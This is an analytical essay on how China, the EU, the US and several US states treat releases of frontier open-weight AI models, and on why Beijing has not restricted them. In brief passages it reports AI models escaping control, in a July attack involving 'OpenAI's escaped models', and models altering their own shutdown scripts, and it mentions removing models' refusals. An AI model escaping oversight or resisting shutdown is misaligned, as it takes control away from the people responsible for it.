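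This kind of secrecy hurt the companies' reputations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades overall. DeepSeek's policy is a large change because it told outsiders which findings should lead the company to keep a model closed. But DeepSeek then took the document down, which made the change harder to rely on.

### Should a company approve its own releases?

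The most serious weakness in DeepSeek's policy is that the company makes every important decision itself. It chooses the tests, assigns the tier, estimates the margin and approves the release. Several members of the ethics committee come from teams whose work depends on releasing models, and outside experts attend only by invitation. For a model stronger than the best closed ones, the policy calls for an internal record rather than the independent audit called for in the framework from Concordia and Z.AI.

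Other leading developers have similar problems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that companies across the industry lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for action. DeepSeek has made some progress on clear triggers, because each tier leads to particular steps. Its thresholds would be measurable if it named the tests and comparison models it uses. It has made the least progress on independent oversight.

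Nobody outside DeepSeek can enforce the policy either, since China's draft export rules would not normally make a release depend on the company's own tests. 刘 doubted whether companies would keep their safety promises when these conflicted with profit. The pressure to release could be strong, since a developer that withholds its best model may lose customers to a rival that does not. A company could also withhold its strongest model in order to charge for it and call the decision a precaution. Without a published analysis, outsiders could not easily tell the difference.

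Defenders of the new policies say critics are wrong to see them as a retreat from openness. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Global Times that they were "not an abandonment of open sourcing, but stricter release thresholds for frontier systems". On this view, developers can withhold only the few models that would be too dangerous if misused and keep releasing the rest, leaving universities and small companies with plenty to download.

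This reply is a good answer to the fear that DeepSeek will stop publishing its models, but not to the objection about enforcement, because a well-designed rule still fails if the company ignores it. DeepSeek could largely meet that objection by publishing its margin analyses, with the dangerous details removed, and by giving an outside auditor the power to delay a release.

Open release provides a check on safety claims that closed models lack. If DeepSeek describes a model as safe to publish, anyone with enough hardware can download the weights, repeat the tests and try removing the refusals. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has some reason not to exaggerate on the model card. But by the time outsiders find an error, people who want to misuse the model may already have copies.

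## Have other governments reconciled open weights with frontier safeguards?

China's government leaves companies such as DeepSeek largely free to decide whether a model is safe to publish. How far this sets China apart depends on whether any other government has done better. None of China's international texts sets a condition for releasing weights, and European and American rules can be checked for such a condition too.

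There was little to compare until recently. Özcan and colleagues noted that 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public at an international summit in Paris in February 2025, without treating the most capable models separately. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

### The EU's exception and its limit

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to setting a condition on open-weight releases. It covers general-purpose models, including large language models. *Article 53* gives their providers four basic duties: keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

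Developers who publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties. If they are based outside the EU, they also don't have to appoint a representative there, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

These exceptions end when a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act's introductory text, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt such a model from the rules. According to Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024), its developer must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against hackers.

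Under the EU's AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or its number of users.

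### Would a Chinese model qualify?

The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text published by Osborne Clarke. Offering a download counts as placing a model on the market, so the Act covers a Chinese developer that puts weights on a website open to Europeans. The developer could exclude the EU in its licence, but under the Commission's guidelines, a business that still built a product on the model and sold it in the EU would take over the developer's duties.

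DeepSeek V4-Pro falls very close to the threshold. Researchers usually estimate training compute as six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 6% below the threshold, but the estimate leaves out the tokens beyond 32 trillion and the later training that turned the model into an assistant, so the true total could easily be above 10²⁵. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would pass the threshold with about 16 trillion tokens, half as many as V4-Pro used.

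K3 might not qualify for the open-source exception anyway. The exception requires a licence that lets people freely use and distribute the model, but Moonshot requires a separate agreement with larger companies that sell access to K3. Under the Commission's guidelines, such requirements are incompatible with a free and open-source licence.

### After the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but kept both the open-source exception and its limit in Article 53. The law's best-known delays concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for one group of these systems.

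Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, also called the compute threshold "outdated" and complained that the Commission's proposal had not raised it. A higher threshold would have put V4-Pro clearly outside the presumption.

The Act does not name a capability that would make publication unlawful. But developers who sign a voluntary code of practice, which helps them comply with the Act, promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Those who don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. Özcan and colleagues noted that the code acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

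The developer still makes the first judgement, as under DeepSeek's own policy, but the Commission can demand information, test the model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing a hosted model would end access to it in Europe. If the weights had been published, the developer could remove its own download page, but everyone who had a copy would keep it.

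These duties also do not apply to most people who modify a model. The guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

### The United States promotes open weights

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, the same month as China's Global AI Governance Action Plan. The American plan encouraged developers to release open models so that start-ups would not depend on a closed provider, organisations could keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics could do better research. The administration also hoped that American open models would become global standards, but it let developers decide whether to make their models open.

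In a separate part of the plan, the administration told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and Chinese models for censorship and security weaknesses. The plan did not make publishing a model's weights conditional on the results. The Chinese chair's statement of 2026 similarly treats openness and safety separately.

The Biden administration also favoured open release in January 2025, when it restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before it took effect. China's draft export controls of October 2026 similarly favour open release.

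### A test for closed models only

By 2026, the US government wanted to review the most powerful models before their release. Trump signed an executive order on June 3 that called for a framework for testing models before release, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the resulting framework, which officials showed to companies on August 4 but did not plan to publish. Companies may submit a model for a 30-day government review before release. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

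It is odd to exclude open-weight models from testing, since nobody can withdraw them after release, while developers can still fix the models that the government does test. The choice made some sense in August because the strongest models were closed. It would make less sense if an open model reached the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly did in October. Mitchell reported that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

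Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that some developers of open models were unsure whether they could submit their models, and that some feared losing customers to closed alternatives that looked "government-approved".

### Keeping Chinese models out

Even if the framework included open models, it might not cover Chinese ones, because it relies on companies wanting good relations with the US government. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He expected restrictions on Chinese models to come through rules on access and government purchasing.

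The Trump administration has considered several restrictions on Chinese AI. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. In August, Axios described the policy as far from resolved.

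The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order became public on October 20. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reported that it dates from July 24, covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, and allows agencies to request exceptions. It does not cover national security systems. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

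The DHS order to remove DeepSeek from federal systems protects government computers from a supplier that the United States distrusts, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using DeepSeek's weights to attack those computers from outside. Removing DeepSeek is also hard, because a software company can build an open model into its product under another name. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking these products as a major challenge.

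In a memorandum described by Fudan University, the White House also alleged "industrial-scale campaigns", mostly based in China, to train models on the outputs of American ones. Punishing developers for this might slow the release of strong Chinese models, but because the penalties would depend on how a model was made, the US government could ban a carefully tested model and leave a dangerous one alone.

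### California and New York

State law is closer to the EU's approach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. If their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, developers of these models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

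SB 53 has no exception for open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights triggers the same duties as launching a chatbot. In its chair's statement, China asked for "safe deployment" but did not specify whether deployment includes publishing weights.

California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to publish a justification within 30 days if they make a major change. A company could not simply take its policy offline the next day, as DeepSeek did. But California does not set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model, and a company could still write a weak policy.

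New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model, open or closed, if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought the law into line with California's. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published frameworks and incident reports instead.

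Neither state law is likely to cover DeepSeek V4-Pro, because its estimated training compute is about a tenth of the threshold. Kimi K3 would have needed roughly 160 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

### The US–China talks

Other governments could put conditions on Chinese open-weight releases only through an agreement with China's government. The Trump administration held its first official talks on AI with China in September 2026. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, had expected open-source risks to be on the agenda.

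*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the talks were part of the two countries' trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed a way for the governments to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On September 24, during Xi's visit to Washington, Trump wrote of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

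After the visit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the relevant passages from the White House and China's State Council, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Neither passage mentions open weights, nor does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

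An incident channel could still be of some use. If criminals attacked American hospitals with a Chinese open model, US officials could tell their Chinese counterparts what the model had done, and the developer could take that into account before its next release.

The plans for November were more relevant to model release. Bessent said the United States hoped to exchange standards with China for testing large models around the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. For open models, that could include testing them with their refusals removed. Public reports do not make clear whether the November round took place.

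Any such agreement would have to deal with the case for openness, which also has supporters outside China. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had used an open Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its attempts. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

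### How far can rules reach?

| Rule or text | Does it set a condition for releasing frontier weights? | What can it do about weights published in China? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly: developers must test models with systemic risk and reduce the risk | Fine the developer or demand withdrawal, if the weights are offered in the EU |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | No | Have CAISI test them |
| US testing framework, 2026 | No; it covers closed models only | Nothing |
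| US order on DeepSeek, 2026 | No | Remove DeepSeek from federal civilian systems |
| California and New York laws | Partly: large developers must disclose risks and follow their own frameworks | Little, since the best-known models probably fall below the compute threshold |
| US–China announcements, September 2026 | No | Let the governments warn each other of incidents |

The EU Act links openness to safeguards most directly, because a developer loses the benefits of an open licence once its model is dangerous enough. The US federal government has no such link and is about as permissive toward domestic open models as China is. Neither country has a clear test for whether a model can be released openly.

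The EU's power over a Chinese developer depends on what the developer stands to lose in Europe. Alibaba would have to take a large fine seriously because it sells cloud services there. A start-up with no European office or customers could ignore a fine more easily, and the Commission might not learn of its model until the public release.

Importing countries have more power over businesses that use the weights. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, including what an AI agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A government can regulate these things at a bank or a hospital wherever the model came from. Such rules would reduce accidents, but attackers would ignore them.

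Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that restricting American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious people once strong models were freely available elsewhere. The same doubt applies to European rules that Chinese developers can avoid. China's own government is best placed to stop a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model.

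## Why has Beijing left the question open?

China's government could stop a company from publishing a model's weights, but it is not publicly known to have done so. Officials have not explained why, so analysts have looked for reasons in speeches, draft rules and conversations with people in the industry. They have suggested several explanations, which could all be true at once, including that officials have not made up their minds, find openness too useful to limit, think the added risk is still small, or believe openness makes AI safer.

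Webster pointed out that people who find China's restraint puzzling must have expected it to restrict open models by now. He compared them to the American scholars who kept asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer.

### An unsettled conflict

Webster himself thinks officials see a real conflict between openness and control and have not decided how to resolve it. He bases this on the formula of "equal emphasis on development and security". China's 2023 measures on generative AI legally commit the state to it. Sheehan pointed out that Xi also used it at WAIC, although the official English version of the speech mentions only "great emphasis on safety and security".

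Officials can quote the formula to support or oppose a release, and analysts disagreed about which half mattered more to Xi. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), concluded that he put stability ahead of near-term gains. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, thought openness was central to the whole speech. On July 8, nine days before the speech, Xi had called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) took this to mean that he had gone from thinking AI might go wrong to thinking it already was.

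The government's actions that summer also suggested indecision. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the Commerce Ministry discussed options with AI companies that went as far as barring public release. Yet the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin in July that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing their model weights. Graylin thought the laboratories might not know about the plans, officials might disagree among themselves, or the planned restriction might be narrower than a general move to closed models. The October draft was indeed narrow, although officials may have disagreed before settling on it.

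Webster expects Chinese officials to curb open releases only when they judge that the security risks they cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

### Too useful to limit

Schaefer called the popularity of Chinese open models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, particularly while the United States offers few cheap open alternatives. She expects the government to use this advantage for as long as it can. In September, Hedlin (2026) noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models were still Chinese.

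Rogier Creemers, who studies China's digital policy at Leiden University, says in Zheng's *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (2026) that foreign users may become customers for other Chinese products. Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, expects a deeper influence. In an article quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, Zhang and a co-author argued that countries using China's open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang called this "using technology to carry rules". This is a scholar's view, not official policy, but it is much franker than China's international texts, which present the same releases as a matter of fairness.

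Openness also helps China cope with American limits on chip exports. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. If a company publishes a model's weights, developers abroad can run and improve the model on their own hardware, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. The Jamestown Foundation said the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights, so it cannot easily stop Chinese models from spreading.

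These advantages may not last. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* argues that openness suits a country that is catching up, and that if China neared the lead, its government and companies would have more reason to protect their weights, talent and intellectual property. It cites early signs of this in reports that China was trying to stop AI specialists from leaving, and in the forced cancellation of Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up. But Liang argues that his own company, DeepSeek, gives away little by publishing weights, because few others can run its models as cheaply. Loke expects the commitment to openness to last, but defines openness broadly enough to include sharing know-how and infrastructure. China could keep that kind of openness while closing its strongest models.

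The benefits explain why the government supports open models, but not why it doesn't require a safety test. It could require one for a handful of flagship models and keep nearly all of the goodwill. Its decision not to makes more sense if officials expect a test would rarely find anything alarming.

### A small added risk

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's collection that while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought it was enough to regulate how people used AI. A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.AI) told the Jamestown Foundation in July that publishing the weights of China's largest models changed little. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States, which has that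 power, already has stronger models. Zhipu publishes its models' weights, so the engineer is not a neutral source.

Webster gave two further reasons why officials might not be alarmed. First, China's networks were already very vulnerable to sabotage and espionage by states such as the US, so a new model changes the form of the danger more than its size. Second, an attacker needs more than a model. Anthropic also had a team of security experts and a great deal of computing power when it used Mythos to find long-hidden software flaws. A Chinese release would matter most to an attacker who already had the skills, computers and motive to attack China but lacked a good enough model.

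Being behind also gives China some warning. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American developers would probably run into any unexpected danger first, because the best open Chinese models trail by about six months. Officials could then block the next release or copy whatever solution the Americans found. The timing of the Commerce Ministry's talks fits this account. The talks began in June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

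This reasoning is mostly about threats to China. A better US model doesn't make a hospital in Accra safer, and a criminal needs far less computing power to attack that hospital than to endanger a large country. The warning also helps only if Chinese officials learn of the danger in time. A lag of a few months leaves little time to write a new rule, though officials could give an informal order quickly.

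Skepticism about loss of control makes the risk look even smaller. Graylin expected proposals about AI escaping human control to make little progress with China's regulators, and thought cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse was more promising. Some developers responded to criticism by saying that Americans would sell China more chips if they really cared about safety, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners.

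Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought Chinese attitudes were beginning to change, and later events partly support him. In September, TC260's framework warned about models that alter their own shutdown scripts, and in December DeepSeek listed loss of control among the four risks it assesses. But neither document is binding, so although loss of control has gained attention in China, no one is yet required to withhold weights because of it.

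### Openness as protection

Some Chinese officials and scholars argue that openness reduces danger. TC260 criticised closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit them. Others worry about dependence on foreign providers. Gu Lingyun, a scholar at Peking University, told a court roundtable in May that open weights were "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". Zhang and a co-author noted that even a Chinese closed model leaves users dependent on its provider. On this view, banning publication of the strongest models would itself create a security risk.

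Hugging Face's defence against the July attack gives this argument some practical support. The company turned to a Chinese model, which Loke identified as GLM-5.2.

Xi made the political case at WAIC, where he objected to "overstretching" national security and "placing one country's security over that of others". Xiao likewise warned in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that barriers raised in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide.

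Chinese replies to American warnings became sharper in December. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said the American industry should not pause AI development unless China joined a global pause. Liu Wei, the Beijing laboratory director who defended the companies' new release limits, told Ma that this kind of argument "instrumentalizes security issues". Another expert in the article objected to using safety to justify technological blockades and dominance. The Global Times also said in an editorial headline that Amodei's call was "about self-interest, not safety".

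The charge has some basis, because companies that sell closed models benefit if customers fear cheap open ones. But their warnings could still be correct.

Chinese scholars have also warned of the risks, and they want limits on some models even though they recognise the value of openness. Gu acknowledged at the same roundtable that nobody can recall published weights or see where they go. Huang Li, in research supported by a national fund, proposed a list of models that developers may not open, including any whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Developers would register general-purpose technology, frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and technology central to national security would normally stay closed.

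### What might change officials' minds

Webster doubts the common speculation that the Communist Party will close models once they help dissidents organise. People in China have to pass several layers of identity checks to get online and use the large platforms, so officials could probably trace anyone who tried to mobilise the public. Developers also train some political limits into their models, and the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. Webster argues that discontent strong enough to overwhelm the state's power to suppress it would threaten the party with or without AI.

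The arguments about political training and computing power are weaker, because users can remove much of that training and can run smaller models on a single GPU. The argument about surveillance is more convincing because dissidents need an audience as well as a model, and the state watches the platforms where they would find one.

Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to China could change officials' minds. A model as capable as Mythos might endanger important Chinese systems if criminals or hostile states could download it. China's reputation could also suffer if people blamed a Chinese model for a disaster, and Webster recalled the accusations China faced over Covid-19.

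A demonstration that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen might also alarm leaders, even if it happened safely in a laboratory. But officials could respond without banning open weights, by requiring developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or to train models to refuse certain requests. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested to Webster that a major incident might lead officials to stop the most advanced open releases, and Webster noted that they could do so without closing every model.

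### What the explanations predict

The explanations imply different things about two events: an open Chinese model reaching the frontier and one causing serious harm. The table shows what each explanation implies, using the analysts' own forecasts where they made them.

| If officials mainly... | When an open Chinese model reaches the frontier | When an open Chinese model causes serious harm |
|---|---|---|
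| have not decided | They adopt light, provisional rules that they can tighten later | They restrict the most advanced models, perhaps by informal order |
| find openness useful | They allow releases while these still win influence, but protect the weights once China has more to lose | They impose limits if the blame costs more than the releases gain |
| think the added risk is small | They start to restrict releases, because Chinese models no longer trail | They impose limits, especially if the victims are Chinese |
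| see openness as protection | They keep releases open and ask for more testing and disclosure | They help defenders use open models and resist calls to close them |

Events between September and December 2026 tested the expectations about a frontier model much better than those about serious harm. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the frontier on a broad index of ability, but there was no publicly confirmed disaster caused by an open Chinese model.

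### September to December 2026

The draft export controls of October 16 fit well with the idea that the government is undecided. Officials had considered barring public release, but chose to require companies to report open releases, which can then normally proceed. They could tighten this system later. Catherine Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that China was not shutting off the supply of models but was "making clear that it can".

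The official message was reassuring. *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (界面新闻, 2026) carried a comment from an account linked to the state broadcaster that the purpose was to draw boundaries, not simply to restrict exports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account said AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual". Such reassurance would be expected if Schaefer is right, since foreign users might look elsewhere if they feared losing access to Chinese models.

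The draft also gives some support to He's forecast of a move towards protection. It would ban exports of models trained on core data and of AI agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. These bans would protect Chinese data and state systems, and do not depend on whether a model would help an attacker abroad. The government has therefore begun to prepare for protection before China has taken the lead, but has not yet applied protection to most open models.

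Moonshot was able to publish K3.1 Pro's weights in the weeks after the draft appeared. If officials had tolerated open releases only because Chinese models were well behind, this would have been a natural time to step in. They may still have thought the risk was small, because a broad index is a poor measure of hacking ability and few people can run such a large model. But the size of the gap alone no longer explains their restraint very well.

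MiniMax, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent announced the December restrictions themselves. Liu called them "self-initiated", and a state-run newspaper presented them as a sign of responsibility. The newspaper's coverage suggests official approval, but it does not show whether officials asked for the restrictions. The companies kept publishing models while reducing particular dangers, which is close to what Webster had described as an alternative to a ban.

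MiniMax decided to reserve M4's full abilities for Chinese institutions. This fits He's prediction that protection will grow better than it fits the belief that openness protects everyone, although fear of misuse would also explain it.

These events best support a combination of Webster's and Schaefer's explanations. Officials are keeping the benefits of open release while building a way to restrict it, and they have not said what would make them use it. A clearer test would come if a company wanted to publish a model that had failed the company's own safety tests, because officials would then have to allow the release or stop it.
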